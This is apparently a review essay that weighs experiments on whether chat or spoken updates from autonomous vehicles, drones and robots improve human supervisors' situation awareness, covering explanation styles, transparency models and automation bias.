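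These averages combine different results. In the playbook group, participants cleared the most boxes when the messages were text, at 14.48 a minute compared with 13.37 with no messages. In the decision-support group, the messages changed which boxes people chose but had no significant effect on how many they cleared. The supervision group's task was the most like supervising an autonomous vehicle, and the messages made no significant difference to any measure of performance in that group. Participants in the supervision group seem to have let the software carry on whether or not it sent them messages.

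Even the overall gain is uncertain because the researchers treated each minute of performance as a separate sample, which gave 240 samples per condition from 24 people. Someone who works quickly in one minute will probably work quickly in the next, so ten minutes from one person provide much less information than one minute from each of ten people. Treating them as equivalent makes chance differences look significant. Bogg and colleagues accept that the extra samples don't make up for the small number of participants, and describe the work as a pilot study.

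They also conclude that the voice itself improved performance, beyond the information in the messages. Their evidence isn't enough to show that voice is better than text. The overall differences they report as significant are between voice and no messages, with text in between, and in the playbook group performance was better with text than with voice.

The voice did seem to make people more willing to take advice. When all the boxes were well away from the centre, the decision-support software sometimes recommended going for high-scoring boxes instead of the most dangerous ones. People acted on 53% of these riskier suggestions when they read them and 75% when they heard them. Bogg adds in his thesis that participants overturned 66% of the recommendations they had accepted within eight seconds, in favour of their own strategy. So the voice may have prompted people to respond quickly without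 determining what they did next.

The simulation froze three times in each trial while participants answered SAGAT questions about the boxes, such as their colour, size, value, speed and distance from the centre. Participants left 70% of the questions blank and got 28% of the rest right, so they answered about 8% of all the questions correctly. Total scores did not differ significantly between silence, text and voice. Comprehension scores varied, but not in the direction the researchers had predicted.

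This result can't show that messages have no effect on awareness. When nearly everyone scores close to zero, even a substantial difference in what people know may barely change the scores. Bogg and colleagues therefore don't consider their prediction about awareness reliably tested.

But they then treat the better performance as an indirect sign that awareness improved, reasoning that good awareness should lead to good performance. This is as circular as inferring lost awareness from an accident, and people could have cleared more boxes simply because a warning identified the next one to clear.

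Workload, as rated on the NASA Task Load Index, also did not differ significantly between the three conditions. With only 24 people this doesn't rule out a modest effect, but there was no sign that listening to the voice made the task harder.

Participants still had clear preferences. On average, they rated the software 19.0 as a teammate when it used the voice, 14.2 when it used text and 14.6 when it gave no messages, and 20 of the 24 liked the voice trial best. Several complained that reading took their eyes off the boxes, although the text was only about five degrees away. One participant remembered two of the 76 text messages. Another liked the voice because they didn't have to check other parts of the screen. Checking less may be a relief in a busy ten minutes, but it could harm awareness as well as help it.

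### When the operator speaks too

In his second experiment, Bogg had the operator talk as well. He borrowed the idea from *shisa kanko*, a Japanese safety practice in which workers point at things and say aloud what they observe, so that they pay attention and remember. If saying "battery 48%" helps an operator remember the number, operators might learn something from what they say to the software.

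Twenty-six people used the playbook arrangement in two 11-minute trials. In the quiet trial, they chose boxes with the keyboard and the software sent no messages. In the speaking trial, they gave orders such as "add one red", and the software acknowledged each order by repeating it and stating the size of the box. It also gave spoken warnings, advice and reports of what it was working on. Bogg slowed the simulation by 20% in both trials so that the voice could finish its sentences.

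Each trial froze six times for a test, alternating between two kinds. In one, people had to recall facts about the boxes, 25 of them on average. In the other, they had to pick which of four pictures showed how part of the screen had looked just before the freeze.

People recalled slightly more facts in the speaking trial, about four (17%) instead of three (13%). They improved only on what the messages had mentioned. Correct answers about colour rose from 32% to 42%, and about size from 18% to 24%. There was no significant improvement for speed, distance, value or the time a box would take to reach the centre. Of Endsley's levels, only perception improved. Comprehension and projection scores stayed between 4% and 7%.

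A similar exchange with an underwater vehicle might help an operator remember that the battery is at 48% without helping them realise that it won't last the mission.

Much of the improvement came from the boxes that people had dealt with most recently. For the latest box, scores were 38% in the speaking trial and 22% in the quiet trial. For boxes that people had not yet sent for processing, scores were 11% in the speaking trial and 14% in the quiet trial. The difference for unsent boxes could easily be due to chance, but Bogg raises the possibility that talking about some objects makes people less aware of the others. If it does, an operator talking about vehicle 2 could lose track of vehicle 5.

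Bogg credits the gain to participants' own speech, since hearing the software had not raised scores in the first experiment. This is hard to accept because those earlier scores were too low to show much. Recall of size, which only the software mentioned, also improved proportionally at least as much as recall of colour, which both the participants and the software mentioned, so hearing a fact seems to have helped too. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the participants and the software started talking in the same trial.

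People performed worse in the speaking trial. They cleared fewer boxes, earned fewer points and let boxes come closer to the centre before clearing them. Bogg suggests that they had become more safety-conscious, because they gave priority to large boxes near the centre. A simpler explanation is that saying "add one red" takes longer than pressing a key, so boxes would have moved further by the time each order went through, and people would have had to deal with the nearest ones first.

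### Why Bogg came to doubt the questions

The picture test gave a very different impression of how much people knew. They chose the right picture 84% of the time in the quiet trial and 86% in the speaking trial, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The difference between the trials could be due to chance.

Bogg's explanation is that much of a person's awareness in a task like this is implicit, meaning they can use it but can't put it into words. In the first experiment, 16 of the 24 participants said they had concentrated on where the boxes were and how they were moving. Few had paid attention to the points each box was worth, although SAGAT included questions about them. If Bogg is right, participants knew enough to direct their attention to the right box, but those questions didn't measure that knowledge.

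That may well be true of boxes sliding across a screen, where someone can see that two are about to collide without noting their colours, but it is less persuasive as a general defence of low scores. Recognising one picture out of four is much easier than recalling 25 facts. Bogg himself points out that people can hold only about four items in working memory, so a freeze that asks for 25 is bound to produce a low percentage.

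How the supervisor will use the knowledge also matters. A vague sense that a vehicle is in trouble may be enough for an operator to look at the right display, but they need to be able to say what is wrong before they can brief a colleague taking over the shift or decide whether to recall the vehicle.

SeeByte's engineers scored 85% on eight questions that they could apparently look up, while Bogg's participants scored 13% to 17% on facts that they had to remember. Scores depend so much on the test that these can't be used to tell which group was better informed.

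### Ten pilots, four drones and an assistant

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested a NASA assistant on a task closer to real supervision. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire and the lines that bulldozers had cleared to contain it. Each pilot completed four trials of about 15 minutes, two with the assistant and two without. Half the pilots started with the assistant.

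Every trial included an emergency. Either a single drone's battery began to drain much too fast, or a change in the weather cut visibility across the whole area. The pilots could respond by choosing from a menu of ready-made actions, such as sending one or all of the drones back to base.

The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100, with a small graph of the last four minutes. Whenever the score changed, it sent a chat message, and the pilot could type "why" to get the reason. Once the score reached 50, the assistant recommended an action and selected it in the menu for the pilot to approve, change or reject. Without the assistant, pilots had the same menu and could still see battery and weather information, but they had to spot the problem and choose an action themselves.

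| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 27.25 | 27.40 |
| Workload | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| Trust, out of 5 | 4.55 | 4.33 |
| Pilots who acted on the battery fault | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the poor visibility | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

None of the differences in the ratings was statistically significant. Dulchinos and colleagues also report no significant difference in objective performance, but they give only descriptive figures for how many pilots acted on the battery fault and the weather. Eight pilots acted on the battery fault only when they had the assistant, and none acted on it only when they didn't. If the assistant made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur in about 1 in 128 experiments. For the weather, where five pilots acted only with the assistant, it would occur in about 1 in 16.

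Pilots with the assistant also tended to act sooner. In the weather emergency, all ten acted, after an average of 33.5 seconds, compared with 66.8 seconds for the five who acted without it. The second average excludes pilots who never acted, so it understates the delay without the assistant.

The assistant clearly stopped emergencies from going unnoticed, and one pilot wrote that the reminder "made sure I didn't miss anything". It is less clear whether the assistant kept pilots informed. In both emergencies, nine of the ten pilots followed its recommendation and the other acted before it arrived, but a pilot could follow a recommendation without knowing which drone was losing power or how long it had left. Half of the pilots also approved an action without previewing it first.

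It is less clear that the conversation helped. The assistant combined a risk score, chat messages, explanations on request and a pre-selected action, and the pilots in the comparison trials had none of these. Simpler alerts, such as a buzzer and a flashing battery symbol, might have saved most of the same drones.

The missed emergencies help explain the nearly identical SART scores. Eight pilots didn't act on a failing battery, most of them because they hadn't noticed it, and people can't account for what they have missed when they rate their own awareness. Dulchinos and colleagues suggest that SART may not be sensitive enough to measure awareness in this task. They also suggest that the assistant may have raised awareness by pointing out risks but lowered it by giving pilots less reason to track the batteries and visibility themselves. Researchers could test whether it lowered awareness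 by freezing the simulation before any message arrived and asking pilots which drone had the least charge.

One rating did favour the assistant. After each pair of trials, pilots rated how far they agreed that the control station gave them enough situation awareness to deal with unplanned events. The average was 4.7 out of 5 with the assistant and 4.0 without it, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The researchers compared many ratings, so one result this close to the threshold could be due to chance. The statement was also about the equipment, so pilots could reasonably agree with it because the equipment would warn them, even if their own awareness was poor.

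### Spoken guidance on the bridge

The most favourable awareness result comes from a 2024 ship navigation study, in which Nishizaki and Hamanaka tested a system that gives novice navigators spoken prompts about their situation. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares report in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* that the system improved both awareness and decisions in simulator experiments using SAGAT, but they do not give the number of navigators or the size of the improvement.

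If the finding holds up, it is most plausible for novices. A beginner may not know that a ship crossing from the right deserves more attention than one falling behind, but can learn this from a prompt. An experienced navigator already knows it, so the benefit may not carry over to SeeByte's engineers or NASA's pilots. The measured benefit also depends on the choice of questions, because people in Bogg's second experiment remembered more only about what they had said or heard. A SAGAT test that covers the same facts as the prompts will therefore make the prompts look more helpful than one that covers the whole scene.

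Speech can also improve an alarm without changing what the operator knows about the wider situation. *Increasing the Usability of Audio Alerts with Voice Instructions on Ship's Bridges* describes a simulator study in which 12 nautical students heard either ordinary alarms or alarms with spoken instructions. The spoken version was easier to learn and understand, and it helped the students find the equipment responsible faster, which left them more attention for navigating. The study compares one alarm with another, so it avoids the main weakness of the NASA study. However, the benefit it demonstrates is in finding the source of an alarm.

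Zhang and colleagues warn that adding layers of information about an automated ship's decisions does not consistently improve awareness, and cite a 2025 simulator experiment by Madsen and colleagues that used SAGAT. Those layers were part of a display, so the result is not direct evidence against chat. But "turning to starboard to give way" is the same explanation on a chart or in a chat window, so if navigators gain little from seeing it on a chart, separate evidence is needed that it helps them in chat.

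How a robot speaks may matter less than how busy the listener is. Wright and colleagues had 32 people do a simulated search with a robot that communicated in either a directive or a non-directive style. Task load affected performance more than style did, although style had some effect on workload and response times. Everyone had some form of dialogue with the robot, so the experiment can help designers choose between styles but can't show whether dialogue is better than none.

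The table sets out the tests that tried to measure awareness itself. The longest continuous trial with a stated length lasted about 15 minutes.

| Study | Design | Awareness measure | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and colleagues | 16 experts, all with map and chat; no comparison | Eight questions during pauses, with displays apparently visible | One mission at eight times normal speed | 85.2% correct; people who used the chat more scored higher |
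| Bogg and colleagues | 24 novices, each with no messages, text and voice | SAGAT | Three trials of 10 minutes | No significant overall difference; 70% of questions left blank |
| Bogg, second experiment | 26 novices, each with a silent trial and one in which person and software both spoke | Recall and recognition questions at freezes | Two trials of 11 minutes | Recall up from 13% to 17%, only for facts spoken aloud; recognition unchanged |
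| Dulchinos and colleagues | 10 drone pilots, each with and without the assistant | SART | Four trials of about 15 minutes | 27.25 with it, 27.40 without; many more pilots acted on emergencies with it |
| Nishizaki and Hamanaka, as summarised by Zhang and colleagues | Novice navigators with spoken prompts in a simulator | SAGAT | Not stated in the review | Awareness improved; no figures in the review |

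## What should an update say?

In Bogg's second experiment, people's memory improved only for facts that they or the software had spoken aloud, so it matters which facts an update includes. The best-known guide to choosing them is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. "Transparency" means that people can see how a machine works. The model's three levels correspond to Endsley's levels of situation awareness, and each adds to the one before.

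For an underwater vehicle that has just left its survey, the updates might read:

- Level 1, what the vehicle is doing: "Vehicle 1 has left its survey and is heading for an object 300 metres to the east. Battery 62%."
- Level 2 adds why: "Its sonar detected the object at 13:58, and the mission plan puts possible mines ahead of the survey."
- Level 3 adds what should happen next, and how certain that is: "Expected to resume the survey at about 14:20 with 50% to 55% of its battery left, depending on the current."

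The levels describe what the message contains, which may differ from what the operator understands. An operator who reads "14:20" can repeat it if asked when the survey will resume, but may not have considered whether 50% is enough to finish the mission. The full message also takes longer to read. At four words a second, it takes about 14 seconds, compared with 5 for the first level alone, and the extra time accumulates for someone supervising six vehicles.

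### Does more transparency help?

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments that compared less transparent automation with more transparent automation. Eight of them used Chen's model. Nine measured situation awareness, and they found either an improvement or no effect. The results depended partly on what people had to do:

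| Task | Experiments | Awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the system's proposals | 6 | Measured once; the result depended on the test | No change | Mostly better at telling good proposals from bad |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Some improvement | Mostly lower or unchanged | Mostly better |
| Monitor only | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Measured once; no effect |

Someone supervising an underwater survey spends most of the time monitoring, the task for which the evidence is weakest, and only occasionally intervenes. Twelve of the 17 experiments also used people who weren't experts in the task. Only one experiment on proposals measured awareness. In it, transparency raised SAGAT scores but not SART self-ratings, so a review of self-ratings alone would have missed the improvement.

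Two of the reviewed studies suggest that including a reason in an update is most useful when the operator couldn't have guessed it. In a nuclear control-room experiment by Skraaning and Jamieson, operators rated their awareness higher when spoken feedback told them what equipment had failed and why. Feedback about what had failed, without the reason, didn't raise their ratings. In another study, a robot gave messages such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". Adding that the turn was to avoid a collision didn't improve awareness, probably because people could work that out for themselves.

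Where the information appears also matters. When Skraaning and Jamieson put details of a plant-wide automated system on separate displays, operators showed no improvement in awareness and became worse at detecting problems in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra displays drew operators' attention away from the process. A chat window beside a map could similarly draw a supervisor's attention away from the map.

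Later work is somewhat more favourable. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe and colleagues had 34 nautical navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and performance but not workload. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* summarises Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis of 89 experiments, which found benefits for awareness, speed and error rates, but a possible increase in over-reliance when the system was wrong.

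The experiments in the 2022 review added each level on top of the last, so they can't show the effect of any one level by itself. Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey designed separate displays for each level in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*. They had 180 people defend cities from missiles in an online game, and gave each of six groups a different display.

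When people did the aiming themselves, those who saw squares marking the most urgent threats hit 74% of the dangerous missiles, about 7 percentage points more than without help. Those who saw lines showing the order in which an automatic aiming aid would attack the targets hit 59%, about 9 points less than without help. Both displays came from the aid's reasoning, but the lines were a level 3 display and the squares only level 2. The lines may have cluttered the screen and distracted people with a plan that the aid wasn't carrying out. Ratings of awareness and workload did not differ significantly between the six displays, even though performance did.

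These were pictures in a game with two-minute rounds, so the result may not apply to a written update such as "back by 14:20". Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a higher level makes an update better.

### Several short reasons or one detailed one

Software can't always tell why a vehicle is doing something, especially when the link is poor. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, studied how MIRIAM should explain the behaviour in that case. They had an expert watch recorded missions and explain the vehicle's behaviour aloud, then turned the explanations into a decision tree. When an operator asks, for example, why the vehicle is spiralling up, MIRIAM compares the tree with the mission's status and history, selects the reasons that fit, and labels its confidence in each as high, medium or low.

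The researchers varied how many reasons the answer gave, which they called completeness, and how much detail each reason included, which they called soundness. They tested three combinations:

- Several detailed reasons: the vehicle may be getting a GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the quality of the data, or moving to its safe depth of five metres.
- One detailed reason: only the likeliest of these.
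- Several brief reasons: the vehicle may be getting a GPS fix or moving to its safe depth.

They left out one brief reason because they thought it would say too little to be useful. Twenty-one people who worked on software for underwater vehicles, seven in each group, watched three videos of missions in which an operator asked MIRIAM questions. After each video they rated how far the explanations had increased their understanding:

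| Average rating out of 7 | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the vehicles work | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| What the vehicles were doing | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |

Several brief reasons did significantly better than either alternative on both ratings. The group that received them also gave the highest ratings for satisfaction and for whether the explanations were worth reading, but those differences could be due to chance. Kulesza and colleagues had earlier found that several detailed reasons worked best in a study of song recommendations. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that their experts already knew the details and found them redundant. A new operator might not know why a vehicle needs a GPS fix before a survey.

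The experts rated how well they understood the missions, but nobody tested their understanding. A short, familiar phrase can seem clear without adding anything, and these people had rated their understanding of underwater vehicles above 6 out of 7 before they started. One objective test would have been to pause the video after the first answer and ask what else the vehicle might be doing, or what it would do next. The analysis also appears to have treated each person's ratings of the three videos as separate observations, which overstates the statistical significance of the results, as in Bogg's first experiment. The ranking changed between videos, and by the third, people who had received one detailed reason gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work.

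People can feel that they understand a system better without their measured understanding improving. In *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style to a Human Team* (Kap, 2022), 46 people led a simulated search-and-rescue team. The software matched its explanation style to the leader's role for some participants and chose styles at random for the others. The matched explanations raised trust, satisfaction and ratings of how understandable the software was, but did not significantly improve measured situation awareness or the team's performance.

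Besides the ratings, another argument for listing several reasons is that the most likely one can change as more data arrives, as MIRIAM's did in the second video. People who had seen only one reason saw the software replace it with another, while the others had known about both from the start. For an operator deciding whether to abort a mission, "GPS fix or safe depth, not yet certain" is more accurate than a confident guess.

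### "Why", "why not" and "what if"

An explanation can also take different forms. Suppose a vessel has finished its survey and is heading home. A causal explanation is that it has visited every point on its route. A contrastive explanation answers a "why not" question, such as why the vessel isn't surveying the area again. A counterfactual explanation answers a "what if" question, such as what the vessel would do if the operator cancelled its return.

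*Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation* (Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues, 2024) compared the three types of explanation in a study of 21 people from the robotics industry and academia, most of whom were familiar with autonomous vehicles. Participants watched videos of simulated maritime missions with each type of explanation and answered multiple-choice questions about what happened. Each question had three options, so guessing would get about 33% right.

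| Correct answers | Causal ("why") | Contrastive ("why not") | Counterfactual ("what if") |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 76% | 70% | 60% |
| The vehicle's internal state, such as sensor readings | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Positions and surroundings | 47% | 78% | 77% |
| Reasons for the vehicle's decisions | 100% | 76% | 55% |

Causal explanations worked best overall but worst for knowing where things were. With "why not" explanations, people did little better than guessing about the vehicle's internal state. If these differences are real, no single style suits every update, and an operator who needs to know why the vehicle turned should get a causal explanation, while one planning around obstacles may learn more from exploring alternatives.

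The samples are small, however. The percentages are consistent with about 63 answers for each style, or three per person, so the gap between 76% and 70% would be only four answers. The 36% is consistent with four correct answers out of 11.

The styles also differed in presentation, with causal explanations appearing as captions and the other two as answers to questions that participants chose. Gavriilidis and colleagues suggest that the captions went by too quickly for people to take in the spatial details. If so, the 47% reflects the captions' timing rather than the style. Participants may have scored perfectly on decisions simply because a caption that gives the reason for a decision already answers a question about it.

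The study had no group without explanations, so the scores can't show how much the explanations added. People scored well above 33% with all three, and the researchers conclude from this that explanations helped. But most of these participants knew the field, and someone watching the video without an explanation can also see where the vessel is and where it is heading. "What if" answers are best suited to choosing between actions, and the scores don't measure that either, because the questions were about what was happening.

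### Templates or generated text

MIRIAM uses templates partly because its likely customers, such as the military and energy companies, prefer predictable wording. Writing a template for every situation takes a long time, so Gavriilidis and colleagues also tested text from language models. In each of three scenarios, participants read three explanations without knowing their source and chose the one that best conveyed the vehicle's state. They preferred a template written by experts 70% of the time and the model's text 15% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, they liked all three.

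Two of the three explanations were always templates, so random choices would have favoured templates two to one. The actual ratio was nearly five to one, which suggests a real preference, though a smaller one than the percentages imply.

The result is weak evidence about current models. The researchers used the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, which date from 2023 and are small by today's standards. They had trained these models on explanations written by GPT-3.5, another older model, so they were comparing experts' sentences with imitations of GPT-3.5's. Even in the causal explanations from Mistral, the best of the three, about one in nine of the details the researchers checked, such as speeds and headings, didn't match its input data.

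A test with the stronger GPT-4 gave a different result. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree to imitate a simulated search-and-rescue agent. For each of the agent's moves, they gave GPT-4 the rules that led the tree to the same move and asked it to explain the move. Twenty-nine people predicted the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation.

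This comes closer to testing projection than any rating does. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with GPT-4's explanations as with none, but people always predicted without an explanation first, so they also had more time to think before the second prediction. Explanations by a human expert worked about as well. GPT-4's explanations also did better than a template, but the template only restated the tree's rules, so it was a much weaker comparison than sentences polished by experts.

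People in this study preferred the human expert's wording to GPT-4's, even though it didn't help them predict the agent's behaviour any better. They also couldn't reliably spot invented details. Some said they liked explanations they knew didn't fit the agent's behaviour, because the explanations could have been true of a different agent. An operator's approval is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is accurate.

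A newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the spoken updates for a robot guide dog in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026). Twelve people, two of them blind or visually impaired and the rest wearing eye masks, followed the robot along a hallway. They heard about obstacles only, about obstacles and the planned path, or about both more often. Ratings for trust and satisfaction were generally highest when people heard about both at the slower rate. That fits Chen's model, since the planned path is information about what will happen next. But Young and colleagues collected ratings and optional comments and didn't test what people knew. The participants were also following the robot rather than supervising it.

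The prompt limited each update to eight words, but two of the paper's three examples have nine. One extra word hardly matters, but it shows why customers who want fixed wording might still choose templates.

The two methods can also work together. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), a structured knowledge base supplies the facts and a language model turns them into sentences. The level of detail can be chosen, and the model can shorten the explanation on request. Most of the model's explanations were shorter and clearer than the knowledge base's own text, but one was unusually long and very hard to read. No user study has tested the method yet.

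### Explaining a failed mission

After a failure, the operator needs to know what led up to it. *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2023), a study from Heriot-Watt University, recruited people online and showed them short videos of robots that failed to complete an inspection. Adding the mission's history to the explanation increased their trust and their confidence that they understood the robot, and helped them keep an accurate mental model, but only if the explanation also included context. Some explanations without enough context left people confident in a mistaken understanding of the robot.

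If an update gives only a history of events, the operator has to infer the cause, and a tidy list may make a wrong inference more convincing. For an underwater vehicle, the history might be "Slowed at 14:03, left its track at 14:10, ended the survey at 14:15". An operator could easily conclude from this that a thruster was faulty. Context such as "The current had risen above the vehicle's limit by 14:00" points to a different cause and a different remedy.

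### What to send and what to leave until someone asks

The usual compromise is a short update with more detail on request, like the "why" command in NASA's drone assistant. Two recent reviews support keeping updates short. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* concludes that people respond best to selective, well-timed explanations, especially when something prompts them, such as low confidence or a risky action. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* describes studies in which giving people several types of explanation at once slowed them down or increased their mental effort.

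Giving detail on request only helps people who ask for it. In the 2003 experiment by Fong and colleagues, nobody asked the robot anything, because they thought they already understood it. An operator who believes the vehicle slowed because of a current won't ask why it slowed. So the most important facts to send unprompted are those that would correct a reasonable but mistaken assumption, such as the fact that the vehicle's goal has changed. Exact depths, sensor readings and the full chain of reasoning can be left until the operator asks.

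A reason is also more useful if the operator can check it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that when people couldn't verify a language model's answer, explanations made them more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's explanations helped people judge its plans more accurately. The results may differ because a plan gives people something to check the explanation against. "Returning because thruster 2 is drawing 30% more power than usual" gives the operator a specific reading to check, unlike "returning because conditions have worsened".

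On these grounds, a good short update for the vehicle that left its survey might be "Vehicle 1 has left its survey to inspect a possible mine. Expected back by 14:20." It names the new goal and briefly gives the reason. The battery forecast can wait until someone asks, unless the detour would leave too little charge to get home. Including the return time gives the operator a reason to ask what happened if 14:20 passes without a report.

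## Do operators come to rely on the assistant instead of following the mission?

An update such as "Expected back by 14:20" gives the operator a reason to check on the vehicle at 14:20, but also a reason not to check before then. If an assistant reports every battery problem, the operator gains little by watching the battery and may stop. They would then know the battery's state just after each message, but that knowledge would grow more out of date until the next one.

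Relying on the assistant instead of following the mission would be a form of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, such as recalling a healthy vehicle on the assistant's wrong advice, and errors of omission, such as missing a failing battery because the assistant didn't flag it.

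### How an experiment could show it

The clearest test would include faults that the assistant misses. Two groups would supervise the same missions with the same map and status table, but only one group would have the assistant. Suppose people without it notice half of all battery faults. If people with it respond to 95% of the faults it announces but notice only 20% of the faults it misses, they have probably stopped watching the battery. Without the comparison group, the gap between 95% and 20% could just mean that unannounced faults are hard to spot. Researchers could also freeze the simulation shortly before and after a message to see whether awareness rises and falls as predicted.

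To test whether operators rely too much on the assistant, an experiment would need it to miss an event after a long run of correct messages. This would probably work only once per person, because anyone who noticed the miss would be more careful afterwards. With one miss each, researchers would need nearly 40 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 20% in the share who notice the event. Only ten pilots tested NASA's drone assistant, and it announced every emergency. Experiments with conversational assistants have mostly studied errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. These are easier to stage.

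### Approving a misread report

An assistant can restate what someone types and ask for confirmation before acting on it. In *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface*, Zaroukian, Bakdash and colleagues (2017) studied how often people catch mistakes at this step. In their study, 161 people walked around a building, read posters and reported facts by smartphone, such as which sport an elephant played. The assistant rewrote each report in a restricted form of English that both people and software could read, and the person accepted or rejected the result.

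The assistant interpreted about 92% of the 2,482 reports correctly. It misread the other 184, typically because of a misspelling or a term that wasn't in its vocabulary. When someone typed that the zebra was in the "solver" room, meaning the silver room, the assistant created a new room called "solver". People accepted 105 of the 184 misreadings, or 57%.

Zaroukian and colleagues offer two explanations for why people accepted rewritten reports that contained mistakes, and both could be true. People may not have known the restricted English or the interface well enough to see the mistakes, or they may have accepted the reports because the assistant was usually right. The researchers hypothesized automation bias, and they took the errors as a sign that some users had failed to maintain situation awareness.

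But people rejected 43% of the misreadings and only about 3.5% of the other reports, so many of them must have been reading what they approved. The "solver" room also repeated the person's own typo, so it would have looked right to anyone who hadn't noticed the mistake. The study didn't compare the assistant with a less accurate one, so it can't show that the assistant's accuracy made people careless. It also didn't measure awareness separately, so inferring a loss of awareness from the errors is circular.

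Some teams worked online and shared a dashboard that updated as reports came in. They accepted 65% of misreadings, compared with 43% for teams that worked offline and saw only their own reports until the end. The researchers suspect that the shared dashboard increased trust or distracted people. On a poster about the study, Zaroukian and colleagues suggest hiding the dashboard, but that would also hide what the team already knows.

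Another possible explanation is that mistakes spread between online teammates. One participant added "eats" to the shared records as a thing rather than an action, and the assistant then misread teammates' reports too. The assistant's misreadings may therefore have been harder for online teams to recognise. The study also treated each report as independent, although one person or one earlier mistake could produce several misreadings.

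### A voice, with and without reasons

In Bogg's first experiment, people accepted more of the software's risky suggestions when they heard them than when they read them. His third experiment tested whether a voice makes people trust software too much.

Thirty-six volunteers, at home during a pandemic lockdown, monitored simulated drones over the English Midlands. When a drone was about to enter restricted airspace illegally, the software recommended contacting it, intercepting it or marking it on the map as a warning to others. Participants could follow the recommendation or choose another action. Each person completed one trial with text messages, one with short messages in a synthetic voice, and one with spoken messages that included reasons for the recommendation, such as there being enough time to try contacting the drone.

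Every recommendation was correct until the last few minutes of the final trial. The software then warned that it could no longer calculate drone speeds reliably, and two of its next four recommendations were wrong. Each person experienced this fault in only one of the three conditions. The percentages Bogg reports imply that the three groups had 10, 15 and 11 people.

| | Text | Voice | Voice with reasons |
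|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed while the software was reliable | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Recommendations followed after the fault warning | No significant change | 72% or 78%; the thesis gives both | 51% |
| People who said the fault reduced their trust | 7 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 4 of 11 |

The voice made people more willing to follow recommendations, and adding reasons made no further difference. All the advice was correct, so this wasn't over-reliance. After the warning, people who heard reasons followed fewer recommendations and looked up the drones' flight plans more often. Those who heard only short messages still followed most recommendations and looked up fewer plans. Bogg concludes that the reasons kept trust from becoming excessive.

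However, the people who heard reasons were no better at identifying the wrong recommendations. Mistakes and penalties rose in all three conditions. Someone who follows two of the four recommendations at random will, on average, accept one good one and reject one bad one, which is two correct judgements out of four, the same as accepting everything. So the 51% shows that people became more cautious, but not that they could tell which recommendations to reject.

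The reasons may not have caused the caution, either. In the condition with reasons, the fault warning was also longer and explained that the software might misjudge a drone's speed and how soon it would enter restricted airspace. People also cut off 87% of the spoken warnings with reasons, compared with 65% of the short ones, although they could still read the message on the screen.

SAGAT scores did not differ between the three conditions, and Bogg did not freeze the simulation again after the fault. His evidence about omissions comes from 14 other drones in each trial, which the software never flagged. Participants acted on only 21% of them, even though acting on some would have earned extra points. Bogg infers that people had come to rely on the software to tell them when to act. That is plausible, but about half of the actions they took could not have earned a reward, so it was reasonable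 to ignore many of these drones. Nobody did the task without recommendations, so the study can't show that people would otherwise have paid the drones more attention.

### When a language model gives the wrong answer

In two recent experiments, people operated a machine or flew an aircraft with language-model assistants that made mistakes. The participants did the task themselves, so these experiments are better evidence about accepting bad advice than about neglecting an autonomous system.

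In *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), 18 people mixed coloured liquids on a laboratory machine while wearing an augmented-reality headset. In the first of three tasks, the assistant gave wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps. The headset showed the relevant page of the correct manual beside the chat, so participants could check each instruction without searching for the page.

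People who trusted the assistant more followed more of its wrong instructions and, according to the eye-tracking data, checked less. But they rated their trust after the task, and those who had caught a mistake would naturally give a lower rating. Noticing errors may therefore have reduced trust, rather than trust keeping people from noticing them. Trust fell after the first task and then levelled off, even though the assistant made no further mistakes.

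*A Pilot Study*, a flight-simulator experiment by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, shows how quickly people can abandon an assistant. It randomly assigned 23 pilots to one of two aids. One was a voice assistant, based on the 2024 model Claude 3 Opus, that answered questions using aircraft manuals and other flying material. The other compared live flight data with past accidents and sent short, unprompted alerts.

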